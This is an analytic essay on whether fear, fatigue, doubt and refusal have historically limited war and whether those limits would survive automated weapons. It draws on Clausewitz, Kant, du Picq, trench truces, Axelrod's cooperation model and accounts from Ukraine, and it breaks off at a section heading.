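# Human Disposition and Human Failings as Limits on War, and Whether They Survive Automation

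## What it means to say that human weakness limits war

An argument that goes back at least to the 1790s holds that most wars stop short of the worst they could become because of the people in them. Soldiers get frightened and tired, many dislike killing, generals hesitate, and sooner or later somebody refuses to go on. The argument has come up again because armies are now handing parts of the soldier's and the commander's work to machines, which don't get tired or frightened.

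Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) give a short modern version of this argument in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. They write that the side that first finds the pain of battle intolerable will probably lose, and that "the consciousness of one's own shortcomings has in the past produced restraint". An AI with neither that awareness nor a sense of pain might have no reason to hold back, and they wonder what would end its wars. They compare it to a chess program without instructions on how the game ends, which could play "to the very last pawn".

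The statement is best treated as a hypothesis. The passage is only a few sentences long and cites no war, battle or study. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Genesis* (2024), a book the same three writers published in the same month as the essay, complained that their forecasts careen "between the dystopian and utopian". The essay has some of the same problem, since a few paragraphs before the passage it suggests that AI could take people out of the fighting entirely and make war less deadly.

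The chess comparison also treats two different problems as one. The chess program lacks a rule, which a programmer can supply, but an AI at war would, on this account, lack a feeling. And chess has no real equivalent of restraint, because players don't leave a piece out of the game for fear of retaliation. A writer for War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that in a limited war both sides restrict their own pieces and moves while still trying to impose their will.

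### Four limits in one claim

In this argument, restraint means using less violence than one could, for any reason, such as mercy, fear, doubt, cost or law. "Shortcomings" is a loose word for the human reasons, and it covers at least four traits, which belong to different people and limit different things.

Reluctance to kill is felt by the person using the weapon, at the moment of using it. Where it exists, it makes fighting less intense, because fewer people shoot. It also makes fighting less cruel, because a soldier may spare an enemy who is hors de combat (out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture, and so legally protected from attack). It does very little to prevent wars, because the people who start them seldom do the killing. It might even make wars longer, if battles between reluctant soldiers are less decisive.

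Fear and exhaustion also limit how hard and how long soldiers can fight. But the exhaustion of whole societies has more effect on how long a war lasts. The military historian Strachan (2026) argues in *How Do Wars End?*, a study for the French institute IRSEM, that battle no longer gives the clear result people expected of it in the eighteenth century. Wars since then have increasingly been decided by which side's economy and society wore out first. Part of that exhaustion is human, in that people have had enough of the war, but part is a shortage of money, steel and fuel, which would also stop an army of robots.

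Doubt and misjudgement are failings of commanders and heads of government. Doubt can keep a leader from starting a war that he isn't sure of winning. It can also hold back escalation to more intense or wider violence, and in *On War* the Prussian general Clausewitz counted it among the reasons armies spend so much of a war standing still. Doubt means knowing that one may be wrong, whereas misjudgement means being wrong, often with complete confidence. A leader who overrates his own army may start a war that a better-informed one would have avoided. Misjudgement restrains war only by luck, as when a general overestimates the enemy and stays put. Kissinger and colleagues are talking about doubt when they credit the consciousness of shortcomings with limiting war.

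Even doubt doesn't always restrain leaders. A leader's doubt about his own chances tends to slow him down, but doubt about what a rival is preparing may well hurry him, as an example in their own essay suggests. They write that for almost all of history each side could know with reasonable certainty where the enemy was and what it could do, and that this knowledge allowed "the informed restraint of lethality". In a race to build the most powerful AI, by contrast, leaders who could trust neither their intelligence reports nor their instincts would put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

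The remaining limit is refusal, by soldiers who desert or disobey and by publics who will no longer accept the taxes or deaths. It raises the threshold for war, meaning how much a government must expect to gain before it uses force, and it can cut a war short, though not reliably. Strachan notes that in Clausewitz's day monarchs made peace with Napoleon after major defeats, but that from 1807 onwards their peoples, living under French occupation, fought on. Those wars might have been shorter if the rulers alone had decided when to stop.

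### Good, weak or unreliable

Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, called war *to anthropon*, "the human thing". Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, describes this as the only definition of war that Thucydides was willing to volunteer. Coker, who was a professor of international relations at the London School of Economics, takes it to mean that people and war shape each other. Soldiers often behave as they do because earlier fighting has changed them. Memories of their own acts, or of things they witnessed, can traumatise very brave men, and most soldiers are able to understand an enemy or feel compassion for him. These reactions seem to limit war, but Coker thinks the motives for fighting are human too. People fight to defend territory, out of loyalty to their group, and because they are influenced by the group's stories about its heroes.

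Thucydides' phrase therefore doesn't specify what sort of creature limits war, and people who say that human weakness limits war can have any of three sorts in mind.

Some people mean that humans are good, at least enough that soldiers recognise the enemy as a person and hold back out of compassion. This is the most attractive version of the claim, but it also assumes the most, because compassion must be common among soldiers and must last in combat.

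Others mean only that humans are weak, and that their weaknesses happen to slow violence down. This can be true even if the first claim is false. Two soldiers behind the same wall might both hold their fire for different reasons. One cannot bring himself to shoot a man. The other hates the enemy and would gladly kill him, but is too scared to raise his head. An observer across the field could not tell them apart. If armies contained only the second kind of soldier, war would still fall short of its worst, but kindness would not be the reason. The claim is compatible with even a very bleak view of human nature. Al-Rodhan, in *AI, War and Transdisciplinary Philosophy* (2023), draws on neuroscience to argue that people are neither moral nor immoral by nature, and that "perceived emotional self-interest" mostly governs their moral compass. People like that would still flee danger and get tired,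 so their weaknesses would still limit war.

The difference matters for automation. Armies have some reason to value compassion, or at least discipline towards prisoners and civilians, but they have stronger reason to get rid of fear and fatigue, which lose battles. If weakness restrains war, then military engineers remove that restraint as they fix the weakness, and they can do so without removing the person. Coker describes drone pilots whose brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements the military monitors for attentiveness. Supervisors can replace a pilot who seems too stressed. He also describes plans at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to improve soldiers with drugs and brain implants.

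The third answer is that human failings can contribute to war and its violence as well as limit them. Coker lists revenge attacks after heavy losses, contempt for the enemy on racial or ethnic grounds, badly trained troops, unclear orders, and the pleasure that some soldiers take in killing. He adds groupthink and confirmation bias, which make people defend what their own side already believes. These are all human failings, and none of them limits war. Some traits can have either effect. Fear of death keeps a soldier behind cover, but in the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's theory, which Coker discusses, a government's fear of its neighbour is part of what makes war possible. Al-Rodhan likewise traces the wish to dominate others to mistrust and fear of them.

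This last answer is the hardest to dispute because it predicts so little. To be useful, it must specify which failing limits war, in whom, and at what point in the war. The weakness version is more specific and therefore easier to refute. Evidence that frightened and exhausted soldiers kill more civilians than calm ones would count against it, at least as a claim about cruelty.

### What a machine replaces

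Strategists distinguish the nature of war from its character. Its nature is what they hold to be true of every war, such as violence, political purpose and chance, while its character changes with weapons and societies. Military officers tend to treat it as settled that war has an enduring nature. *War Becoming Phantasmal*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, describes military professionals who stubbornly resist any questioning of this idea. Until recently, nobody could test whether human weakness belongs to the nature of war or merely to its character, because people did all the fighting and deciding in every war.

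An essay in Big Think takes the radical view that AI would give war a new nature. Its argument is that human brains evolved to find food and partners, form coalitions and avoid lions, and that strategy grew out of contests between such brains, whereas an AI would have none of those aims and would pursue only victory. This rests heavily on an assumption, made in an aside, that somebody will program the machine that way. A government that wanted a province, or a ceasefire by spring, could presumably give its machines that aim instead. Political purpose would then survive, and the means would change. The loss of fear and fatigue could still make such a war far worse, whichever of the two words one applies to the change.

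"Automation" covers several kinds of system, and they don't remove the same person.

- A remote weapon is one that a person steers and fires from a distance. It takes away most of the operator's physical danger, and with it most of the fear. The operator still has to decide to kill, and can still refuse.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Nobody is there at the moment of attack to feel reluctant or afraid. The commander who activates it remains, and so does the public that pays for it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) noted that many drones and other weapons systems already had fully automated modes of engagement.
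- A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. On paper it removes nobody. What it can change is the person's doubt, since a confident recommendation may settle a question on which a commander would otherwise have hesitated.

Most of the attention goes to the step from remote weapons to autonomous ones. A contributor to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, expects AI to eliminate the remote operators too. But AI decision support also affects people higher up. *Promise or Peril?* (McCauley, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how AI may change the way leaders think about war, prepare for it and decide to begin it. Doubt limits war by restraining leaders at this level, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not address AI's influence on them.

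Many people hope to keep the old limits by keeping human control, which means a person's real ability to understand, approve, stop or change an attack. Coker thinks the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots use "meaningful human control" to mean a manual override switch, intended to keep people ultimately responsible and stop them from subcontracting the choice of targets to a computer. A switch alone gives an operator little control if they have ten seconds to decide and don't know why the software picked the target.

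### What it would take for a limit to survive

Anyone who claims that one of the four limits will outlast automation first has to show that the trait restrained people and that nothing else explains the restraint. An army may halt because its soldiers are worn out or because it has run out of shells, and replacing the soldiers with machines affects only the first cause.

After automation, the limit can survive in two ways. One is that the person with the trait stays at the point in the war where it used to work, with enough time, knowledge and authority to act on it. This requires more than keeping a human somewhere in the process. Fear limited the fighting because people within range of the enemy felt it, and an official who approves a list of targets from an office has no comparable fear. The same official may have plenty of doubt, so doubt could still limit war even if fear no longer does.

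A limit can also survive automation if something else replaces the human trait behind it, such as a rule in the software or a machine built to stop when its uncertainty is high. The problem is that the machine's owner can change its settings when they become inconvenient, whereas no general could switch off his soldiers' fear. Any of ten thousand soldiers might balk at an order, and some will, but ten thousand copies of one program will probably all carry it out or all fail to.

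If automation removes a human trait that limits war, the loss may not be great if that trait did more harm than good. Judging this requires comparing the consequences of a machine's errors with those of similar wrongdoing by a human soldier. *A Neurophilosophy of Autonomous Weapons and Warfare* (Al-Rodhan, 2020) begins with this comparison. Comparing the machine with an ideally merciful soldier, or the soldier with a machine that never errs, would decide the question in advance.

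Finally, one side in a war may automate while the other doesn't. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. Whatever software the attacker uses, the people being bombed still decide how much they will bear. For a war to continue until one side has nothing left to fight with, that human limit would have to fail on both sides, or the winning side would have to refuse a surrender.

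## Clausewitz and Kant on why real wars stop short of the extreme (1795–1832)

In 1795 Immanuel Kant published *Perpetual Peace*, a short book laid out like a treaty. One article requires every state to have a republican constitution, by which Kant meant a representative government whose executive doesn't also make the laws. Such a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war, and Kant expected citizens to be slow to give it. They would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own pockets, repair the damage, and carry a debt that later wars would stop them from ever paying off. Kant thought a monarch who treats the state as his property would give up none of his banquets, hunts or country palaces, so he could start a war on a whim and leave the diplomats to justify it.

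Kant's argument doesn't require people to be good. Citizens only have to dislike suffering and paying, and elsewhere in the book he claims that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. But the people who consent to a war must also bear its burdens. Kant saw this problem in the case of money, and he wanted to forbid states to borrow for their foreign quarrels because credit makes wars too easy to start. He also wanted to abolish standing armies, partly because hiring men to kill or be killed uses them as machines in the state's hands. On his argument, an army of actual machines would make wars easier to start, much as credit does, because it would spare citizens one of the burdens. Political scientists have since tested in experiments whether people support a war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.

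Kant, explaining why governments might not start wars, assumed that citizens would weigh the hardships a war would bring them. Clausewitz, who had fought against republican France as a boy, thought the mood of the masses could either restrain a war or intensify it. A small political aim will produce a small war if the people are indifferent, but if two nations already hate each other, a trifling quarrel can set off a war far out of proportion to it.

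Clausewitz learned something from Kant at second hand. A memoir in the English edition of *On War* retells a dinner-table story from a General Brandt, who said Clausewitz had been a pupil of the philosopher Kiesewetter and had learned Kant from him in a very diluted form. Kant's influence probably shows most in how Clausewitz first works out the pure concept of war and then asks why real wars don't look like it.

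### Ideal war and real war

*On War* was published from 1832, after Clausewitz's death. He defines war as an act of violence meant to make an opponent do our will, and compares it to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. He gives three reasons why both sides would go to the extreme if nothing outside the fight interfered.

- A fighter who uses all his force, whatever the bloodshed, will beat one who holds back. The one who holds back must therefore follow him.
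- Until I have disarmed my enemy, he may disarm me. Neither of us can safely settle for less.
- The enemy's power to resist is the product of his means and the strength of his will. I estimate that product and try to raise enough of my own to beat it. He does the same with mine, so I have to raise more.

Clausewitz called these reciprocal actions, and they lead to ideal war. None of them depends on hatred or cruelty. Their logic would drive two wrestlers without feelings to the same extreme, which is why it seems to fit machines so well.

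Clausewitz didn't think real wars reached the extreme. To do so, a war would have to break out suddenly, with no connection to the earlier history of the states fighting it. A single blow, or several at once, would have to settle it, and neither side could expect later politics to change the result.

Real wars don't meet these conditions, partly because of human nature. Each side can judge the other by how it actually behaves, and people always fall somewhat short of perfection. They also dislike enormous efforts, so they put less into the first battle if a later one might still make up for a loss. Other obstacles would limit any fighting force. A country can't bring all its fortresses, rivers and people into action at once, and its allies may join late or stay out. A defeated state may also see its defeat as a temporary misfortune that a future alliance could reverse, so it makes less sense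 for the winner to stake everything on victory.

Clausewitz noticed that when one side leaves something undone out of weakness, the other gains a sound reason to limit its own effort. The process that drives both sides to greater effort can therefore also lead both to reduce it, provided each has some weakness for the other to respond to. If one army stops getting tired, its enemy can no longer safely hold back, even if the enemy's own soldiers tire as before.

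### Why armies stand still

Clausewitz reasoned that even a small war ought to go on without a break, because one side always has a reason to act. At any given moment, circumstances must favour one side. If waiting a month would help one commander, it would hurt the other, who should therefore attack today. If the two are evenly matched, the side that started the war should act, because it still wants something it hasn't got.

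Historically, however, armies in the field did nothing most of the time. Clausewitz's brief explanation is that war "still wears the chains of human weakness", since men seek out dangers they also fear. His longer explanation has three parts, which he compares to counterweights that keep a mechanism from running too fast.

The first is timidity, which Clausewitz describes as the "dread of danger and responsibility". It includes the soldier's fear of dying and the general's fear of blame. In war, ordinary people seem to need stronger and more frequent urging to keep going, and the thought of what the war is for is seldom enough.

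The next restraint is imperfect perception and judgement. A commander hardly knows his own position from one moment to the next, and he has to guess the enemy's from slight evidence while the enemy tries to hide it. Both commanders may therefore conclude that they gain by waiting, and although one of them must be wrong, neither attacks in the meantime.

The last counterweight is the strength of defence, which Clausewitz explains with arithmetic. Suppose two armies each have strength *a*, and fighting on the defensive is worth *b*. An army that attacks gives up that advantage and hands it to the enemy, so it fights with *a* − *b* against *a* + *b*, a difference of 2*b*. If the armies are unequal, the stronger one therefore needs a lead of more than 2*b* before an attack makes sense. For example, if the armies have strengths of 13 and 10 and defence is worth 2, neither should attack, because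 the stronger would fight with 11 against 12 and the weaker with 8 against 15.

Of these three, only timidity slows armies just because they consist of people. The effect of ignorance is less certain. Clausewitz admits, in the passage of Book I headed *A second ground consists in the imperfect knowledge of circumstances*, that bad information might make a general attack too early as often as too late. He thinks it causes delay on balance because people tend to overrate an enemy rather than underrate him, and "it lies in human nature to do so". The restraining effect of ignorance therefore depends entirely on this bias, and he gives no examples of it, which is weak support for a general law about war. An automated planning system with equally poor information and no such bias would presumably attack too early about as often as too late.

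In the same pages Clausewitz says that pauses in a war dull the sense of danger and give the losing side time to recover. When a war moves slowly, a general can repair his mistakes, so he can act on probabilities and stay well below full effort. Anything that speeds up a war therefore removes the time for recovery and correction that makes this restraint possible.

### Taking out fear and ignorance

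Even if both commanders were fearless and perfectly informed, defence would keep its advantage, and neither should attack without a lead of more than 2*b*. Clausewitz thought the superiority of defence was "very great" and that it explained most of the pauses in war. His account therefore implies that an army with no human weaknesses would still be inactive for a good deal of the time.

How much time depends on *b*, which depends on the weapons and the ground. According to a footnote in the English edition, he was writing some years before long-range weapons came in. If robots and drones made attack easier than defence, the pauses would disappear even with nervous humans in command, and if they made defence stronger, there would be more pauses. We can't tell which will happen by studying human nature.

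Weak motives would also remain under automation. Clausewitz didn't believe that his three counterweights could explain why armies in the older wars spent nine-tenths of their time inactive. Those wars were about minor interests. Some were little more than an armed threat to support negotiations, or a treaty obligation that a government did as little as it could to fulfill. Cabinets with little to gain didn't want to risk much, and a cabinet with an army of machines would be just as reluctant, as long as the machines were expensive and the enemy could hit back.

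Policy would remain a limit on war as long as governments set the machines' aims. For Clausewitz, the political object sets the standard for the effort in real wars, so a government can stop when it has what it wanted.

Clausewitz believed that human weakness restrains war, but he attributed more of the restraint to several other limits. He therefore supports the human-weakness thesis less than his phrase about chains suggests.

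### Napoleon

Clausewitz thought the wars of the French Revolution, and above all Bonaparte's campaigns, were an exception because they had reached the unlimited energy that his theory called natural. There is no reason to think the soldiers in those armies feared cannon fire less than their grandfathers had, but their circumstances had changed. In his chapter on pauses, Clausewitz allows that timidity gives way under an enterprising commander who is at home in war, or under heavy pressure from above. France had such a commander, and its people had strong motives to fight. Fear and fatigue evidently slow armies but do not set a fixed limit on violence, and a determined enough state can override them even though soldiers still feel them.

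Clausewitz also warned that the limited wars of the eighteenth century worked only on the unspoken condition that the opponent did no better. Frederick the Great surprised the Austrians while they kept to their old habits, and the French then drove the old powers "from Chalons to Moscow". A government restrained by habit or weakness is safe only until it faces an opponent without that restraint. Any state whose army still depended on people would face the same pressure from a rival whose army did not.

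Yet Napoleon's aims towards the other great powers were quite restrained by later standards, as Bassford notes in *Clausewitz's Categories of War*. After Prussia's defeats in 1806–07, France occupied it, took much of its territory and forced it into an alliance, but left its royal family on the throne. The wars Clausewitz describes generally end with a treaty, and both sides survive as states. This limit came from what Napoleon wanted, and it remained after most of the other limits had gone.

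Bassford (2023), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, is mainly concerned that readers often treat "absolute war" and "ideal war" as the same thing. He blames Clausewitz for this confusion, and to some extent the English translations. Ideal war, in Book I of *On War*, is an exercise in pure logic that ignores time, space and politics, and no commander should try to imitate it. The formal term "absolute war" occurs only six times in *On War*, five of them in Book VIII, and never in Book I, which Clausewitz revised late in his life. In Book VIII he is inconsistent about it, writing in one place that his generation had seen warfare reach absolute perfection and in another that nobody has ever achieved it. Bassford concludes that Clausewitz was experimenting with the idea and then dropped it.

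*The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz*, in Military Strategy Magazine, offers a different reading. It translates the German for "absolute war" as "pure war", in line with Kant's habit of isolating the essence of a concept, and treats the remark about Napoleon as a lapse. Bassford's reading seems better supported, because it explains why the term is absent from Book I. On either reading, no real army can reach the pure extreme. Machines couldn't either, because they take time to move, occupy particular places, and serve governments with particular aims. But they might fight with Napoleon's energy under an ordinary general, since nobody would have to drive frightened men forward.

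### Friction, and whether machines have it

Timidity and bad information keep commanders from deciding to act. Once they have decided, they face what Clausewitz calls friction, the accidents, errors and fatigue that make simple things hard. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey before night. The next station has no fresh horses, then the road is hilly and bad, and he is glad to reach a miserable inn in the dark. In war such incidents accumulate, so an army always does less than it planned.

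*Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) divides the sources of friction into danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance. Danger and exertion act through human bodies and nerves, so a robot would avoid most of their effects, but bad roads and bad luck would still slow it down.

Hoffman takes roughly that position in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, an article in the US Army's journal Parameters from the winter of 2017–18. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, had said in 2017 that he was starting to believe AI would change the nature of war. Hoffman, a former Marine officer, expects autonomous systems to reduce the friction that comes from tired and frightened soldiers, but mainly in the fighting itself. He also expects them to add friction, because machines break down, algorithms degrade, and a system that learns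 may learn something its owners never intended. At headquarters, better analysis might reduce bias, but an enemy who had corrupted the database could cause the whole staff to miscalculate. Hoffman is less clear about war's nature. He calls politically directed violence the most enduring part of it, but concludes that both the nature and the character of war will change. The two statements are compatible only if a change of degree counts as a change of nature.

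Hughes (2020), a US Air Force pilot, is more pessimistic about the machines. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* gives four reasons why AI will thicken the fog of war. New technology leads armies to demand more of each person, so people are no less overloaded. AI also interprets behaviour differently from the way people do, leaves less time for decisions, and gives both sides new ways to deceive. As examples of deception, Hughes cites one team that made a driverless car read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking a few strips of tape on it, and another that painted a toy-sized turtle so that software kept identifying it as a rifle. Better engineering has presumably dealt with those particular tricks, and Hughes expected it to deal with some later ones, but not all.

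Even if he and Hoffman are right that friction will survive, restraint may not. Human friction mostly slows an army down, as when a column gets lost or the men are too tired to march, but a machine's error may just as well set off an attack. Hughes describes a RAND wargame on deterrence in which human players pulled forces back to calm things down, and the machines tended to treat this as an advantage to pursue. When players moved forces forward only to show determination, the machines tended to treat it as an imminent threat and engage. A single wargame is slight evidence about real systems, but this one illustrates how a war could be full of misunderstandings, as Clausewitz said wars always are, without being slowed by them.

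People remove friction as well as cause it. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* discusses David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The Navy's programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs, and nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. An army without people would avoid the friction caused by their fatigue, but it would have nobody to notice when something was broken.

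Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb have turned this into a general argument. *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. Georgia Tech's summary of the article divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and assigns judgement to humans. In Lindsay's example, a forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. In war, data are poor and people endlessly dispute the aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more reliance on AI to make people more important. Their earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), opens with Clausewitz's remark that no model can support a commander at all times, because talent works outside the rules.

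The point about judgement seems right and has held up better than the description of the technology. In 2023 Lindsay could treat current AI as automated prediction, which is only part of making a decision, but software agents now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone still has to decide what a war is worth. But the argument doesn't establish that the people who make this judgement will be restrained. They may be more important than before but far from the danger, with only the dread of responsibility to slow them down.

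Compagnoni agrees that existing AI does not overturn Clausewitz's theory, but he considers the opposite extreme, a future system far more intelligent than any human. Such a system would adjust at once to every event and suffer almost no friction compared with us. Two of them might compute the outcome of a battle, agree on it, and each destroy the forces it would have lost, without fighting. Clausewitz had already considered a war that opponents settle by comparing figures, "a kind of algebraic action", and thought that the passions of 1813–15 had refuted the idea. In practice, too, a government that was predicted to lose would still have its weapons and a strong reason to doubt the calculation. Compagnoni himself concedes that perfect knowledge is impossible, because small errors in describing a battle grow into large ones. His article is openly speculative, and is most useful for showing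 how much would have to change before friction disappeared.

The motives for war would survive even if its friction didn't. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay published in the Texas National Security Review in March 2025, takes its list of motives from Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys explained their empire by fear, honour and interest. The essay argues that these motives will also drive wars between machines, and make them easier to start and harder to finish. One of its cases is the March 1945 raid on Tokyo, in which 334 American bombers dropped 1,500 tons of incendiaries and killed over 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Humans controlled the raid throughout, and fear of losing more American lives was one reason for it. The essay also predicts that armies will keep trying to kill people, because human suffering affects a government's will far more than wrecked equipment does. This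 fits Bassford's account of limited wars, in which one side wins by wearing down the other's will to continue, as North Vietnam did with the United States. But people fought all these wars, so they are better evidence that fear can make leaders ruthless than that removing soldiers would make a war last longer.

Speed may be the greatest danger to Clausewitz's remaining limits. The governments he described had weeks of inactivity between battles in which to decide that a province was no longer worth fighting for. Hoffman quotes a Marine general, James Cartwright, who predicted that the decision cycle of the future would last microseconds. Hoffman asks whether political direction would then pass to the machines, weaken or vanish. Compagnoni worries that even with a powerful AI that has no mind of its own, if one side's system attacks without pause, the other's must defend without pause. Programmers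 can write political limits into both systems beforehand, but policy has less influence once the fighting has begun.

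## Whether soldiers hold back from killing (1860s to the present)

Clausewitz counted fear among the things that slow a war down, but he was thinking largely of generals. Charles Ardant du Picq, a French colonel, wanted to know what fear did to ordinary soldiers. In the 1860s he sent other officers a questionnaire about what their soldiers had done in battle. Few replied, so he worked mainly from ancient historians and his own campaigns in the Crimea, Syria and Algeria. A Prussian shell fatally wounded him in 1870, and his papers later came out as *Battle Studies*. Faszcza, in an article on du Picq's combat psychology, calls him the first who dared to write about fear as the fundamental emotion of combat. That seems generous, since Clausewitz had already written about timidity, but du Picq did base his whole account of battle on fear.

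Du Picq thought that men go into battle to win and would much rather win without fighting. Each man can stand a certain amount of terror, and past that point he runs. Two lines of troops therefore hardly ever collide, because one loses its nerve and turns before they meet. Discipline raises a soldier's limit, and so does the company of men he has known for years, but du Picq didn't believe anything could remove it.

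Part of his evidence was the casualties of ancient battles. At Pharsalus in 48 BC, Caesar claimed to have lost about 200 men and killed 15,000 of Pompey's. Caesar had reason to exaggerate his success, but ancient writers report similarly lopsided losses for many battles. Such losses make sense if few men died while both lines held and the slaughter began when one side ran. If the lines had fought until one ran out of men, we would expect the winners to have lost far more. On this account, fear cut the fighting short but also led to most of the deaths, because men who are running away can't defend themselves.

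Du Picq also noticed that soldiers with rifles often fired without aiming, and that many of their shots went into the air. He blamed nerves, but a century later Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, attributed the same behaviour to reluctance to kill. A newspaper column, Sentinel Assam's *The Voice Within*, quotes him calling the deliberate miss "a very subtle form of disobedience". Much of the later dispute arises because nerves and reluctance are hard to tell apart.

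### The quiet trenches of 1914–18

On the Western Front, two battalions might face each other for weeks across a few hundred yards, and many came to an understanding to hold back from fighting, which soldiers called "live and let live". The sociologist Tony Ashworth described the practice in a 1968 paper and then at length in a book, *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). An essay on the website Libcom, *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier*, says the paper drew on participants' accounts, battalion histories and military records. Ashworth roughly estimated that the practice occurred on about a third of British tours in the line. That is a lot, given that commanders had forbidden it, but it also means that the men fought on most tours.

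Open truces, such as the one at Christmas 1914, were easy for officers to see and stop, while quieter arrangements lasted longer. Each side might leave the other alone at breakfast, or while working parties were out mending wire. The editor of a First World War blog that reprinted an article by Wilson (2018) suspects that much of this was practical and needed no communication, since troops who went hungry because the enemy had shelled their ration parties would make sure the enemy went hungry too.

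When headquarters insisted that the men fire, they could do so without hurting anyone. A battery would shell the same crossroads at the same time every evening, and the troops opposite learned to avoid it. Snipers would shoot at one spot on the wall of an empty cottage until they had cut a hole in it. This ritual firing satisfied the staff, who wanted to see ammunition used, and the enemy could see that the marksmen were good enough to kill and had chosen not to.

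These arrangements held mainly because each side expected the other to fire back. One British officer wrote home that his men never used their rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because three came back for every one they sent over. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, an article mostly about the Second World War, likewise writes that informal ceasefires had as much to do with not wanting to die for no reason as with not wanting to kill.

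Ashworth thought raids did the most to destroy the system. A raiding party crossed no man's land, usually at night, to kill or capture whoever was in the opposite trench. The British command ordered raids more and more often from 1915, largely to keep the troops aggressive. Soldiers could fake a bombardment or a patrol but not a raid, because the staff expected prisoners, or at least casualties. Each raid also left dead men whose friends wanted revenge, and neither side could now predict when the other would attack. Commanders broke up the truces without necessarily understanding how they had worked.

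### Axelrod's model of the truces

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's material in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to explain how enemies can cooperate without trusting each other. He treated the two battalions as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if both hold back.

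| | They hold fire | They shoot to kill |
|---|---|---|
| We hold fire | 3 for each side | 0 for us, 5 for them |
| We shoot to kill | 5 for us, 0 for them | 1 for each side |

If the battalions met only once, both would shoot and get 1. But suppose that after each round they will meet again with probability *w*, and that the enemy plays tit-for-tat, holding fire at first and then copying whatever we did in the previous round. If we keep holding fire too, our expected total is 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

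A battalion that always shoots gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). This is no better than holding fire if *w* is at least 1/2. A battalion could instead alternate, shooting in one round and holding fire in the next while the enemy retaliates. It then gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Holding fire every round does at least as well only if 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, which means *w* must be at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that no other pattern of shooting requires a higher *w*.

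If two battalions have a 60 per cent chance of meeting again, holding fire is worth 7.5, constant shooting 6.5 and alternating about 7.8, so a selfish battalion would alternate and the truce would fail. At 90 per cent, holding fire is worth 30, constant shooting 14 and alternating about 26, so the truce holds. Trench warfare kept the chance of another meeting high, whereas an army on the move might never see the same enemy twice.

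The exact threshold depends on payoffs that nobody has measured in a trench. The statistician Andrew Gelman has a more basic objection: the soldiers weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who puts his head up to shoot exposes himself, and killing one German barely improves his chances of going home. If shooting at a peaceful enemy is worth only 2 instead of 5, holding fire is the best reply to an enemy who holds fire, even if the two sides will never meet again. Gelman thinks we need to explain why soldiers shot at all, and his explanation is that their officers made them.

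I think Gelman is right about riflemen. But gunners some miles behind the line risked much less by firing, and the enemy's return fire fell on the infantry in front of them. Axelrod reports that infantrymen used to greet a new artillery observer by saying they hoped he wasn't going to start trouble.

Axelrod's strict tit-for-tat also handles accidents badly. If one shell lands in the wrong place, two sides that both follow it will take turns punishing each other indefinitely. Soldiers could handle accidents better, as in one incident Axelrod retells, when a German shouted an apology to the British after a sudden salvo and blamed the Prussian artillery.

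Tit-for-tat doesn't require pity or even the feeling of fear. Axelrod had first tested it in a tournament between computer programs, which it won, so two automated armies could in principle reach the same kind of truce. But the trench truces existed because the soldiers wanted to survive the week, while their generals wanted to wear the enemy down. A machine has no such interest of its own unless somebody supplies one, so it would pursue the general's aims.

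### A drone that didn't drop its grenade

A similar calculation seems to have stopped an attack in Ukraine. Reed, who served in Iraq, worked in Afghanistan as a contractor and then joined Ukraine's International Legion, tells the story in *Keep the Human in the Loop* (2026). In the summer of 2022 he was in a quiet sector in the forests of Kharkiv, where the Siverskyi Donets river separated the two sides. An NGO had sent him a small drone that could drop grenades. He wanted his first confirmed kill and asked his platoon commander, Janusz, whether he could attack a Russian observation post. Janusz said no. He said that nobody needed to die, and that if they killed Russians, the Russians would take revenge and kill some of the platoon.

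This is one man's testimony about a conversation four years earlier, and he offers no second witness. It does show a commander reasoning much as the trench soldiers did. The man with the weapon was keen to use it, but the commander had to think about the whole platoon and held him back. Reed says he has never been sure that a machine would have reached the same decision. But the reason Janusz gave was mostly about reprisals, and a program could be set to take those into account.

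Reed describes a different kind of restraint of his own. In the Iraqi village of Tarmiyah in 2009, he sat behind a machine gun through a twenty-minute firefight, with a house full of women and children in his sector, and never fired. He doesn't present either episode as typical. He thinks the willingness to kill at the front in Ukraine is close to total. He writes that he heard drone pilots there discuss attacking Russian medics, and that drones on both sides have returned to kill men who were already dying.

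### Marshall's ratio of fire

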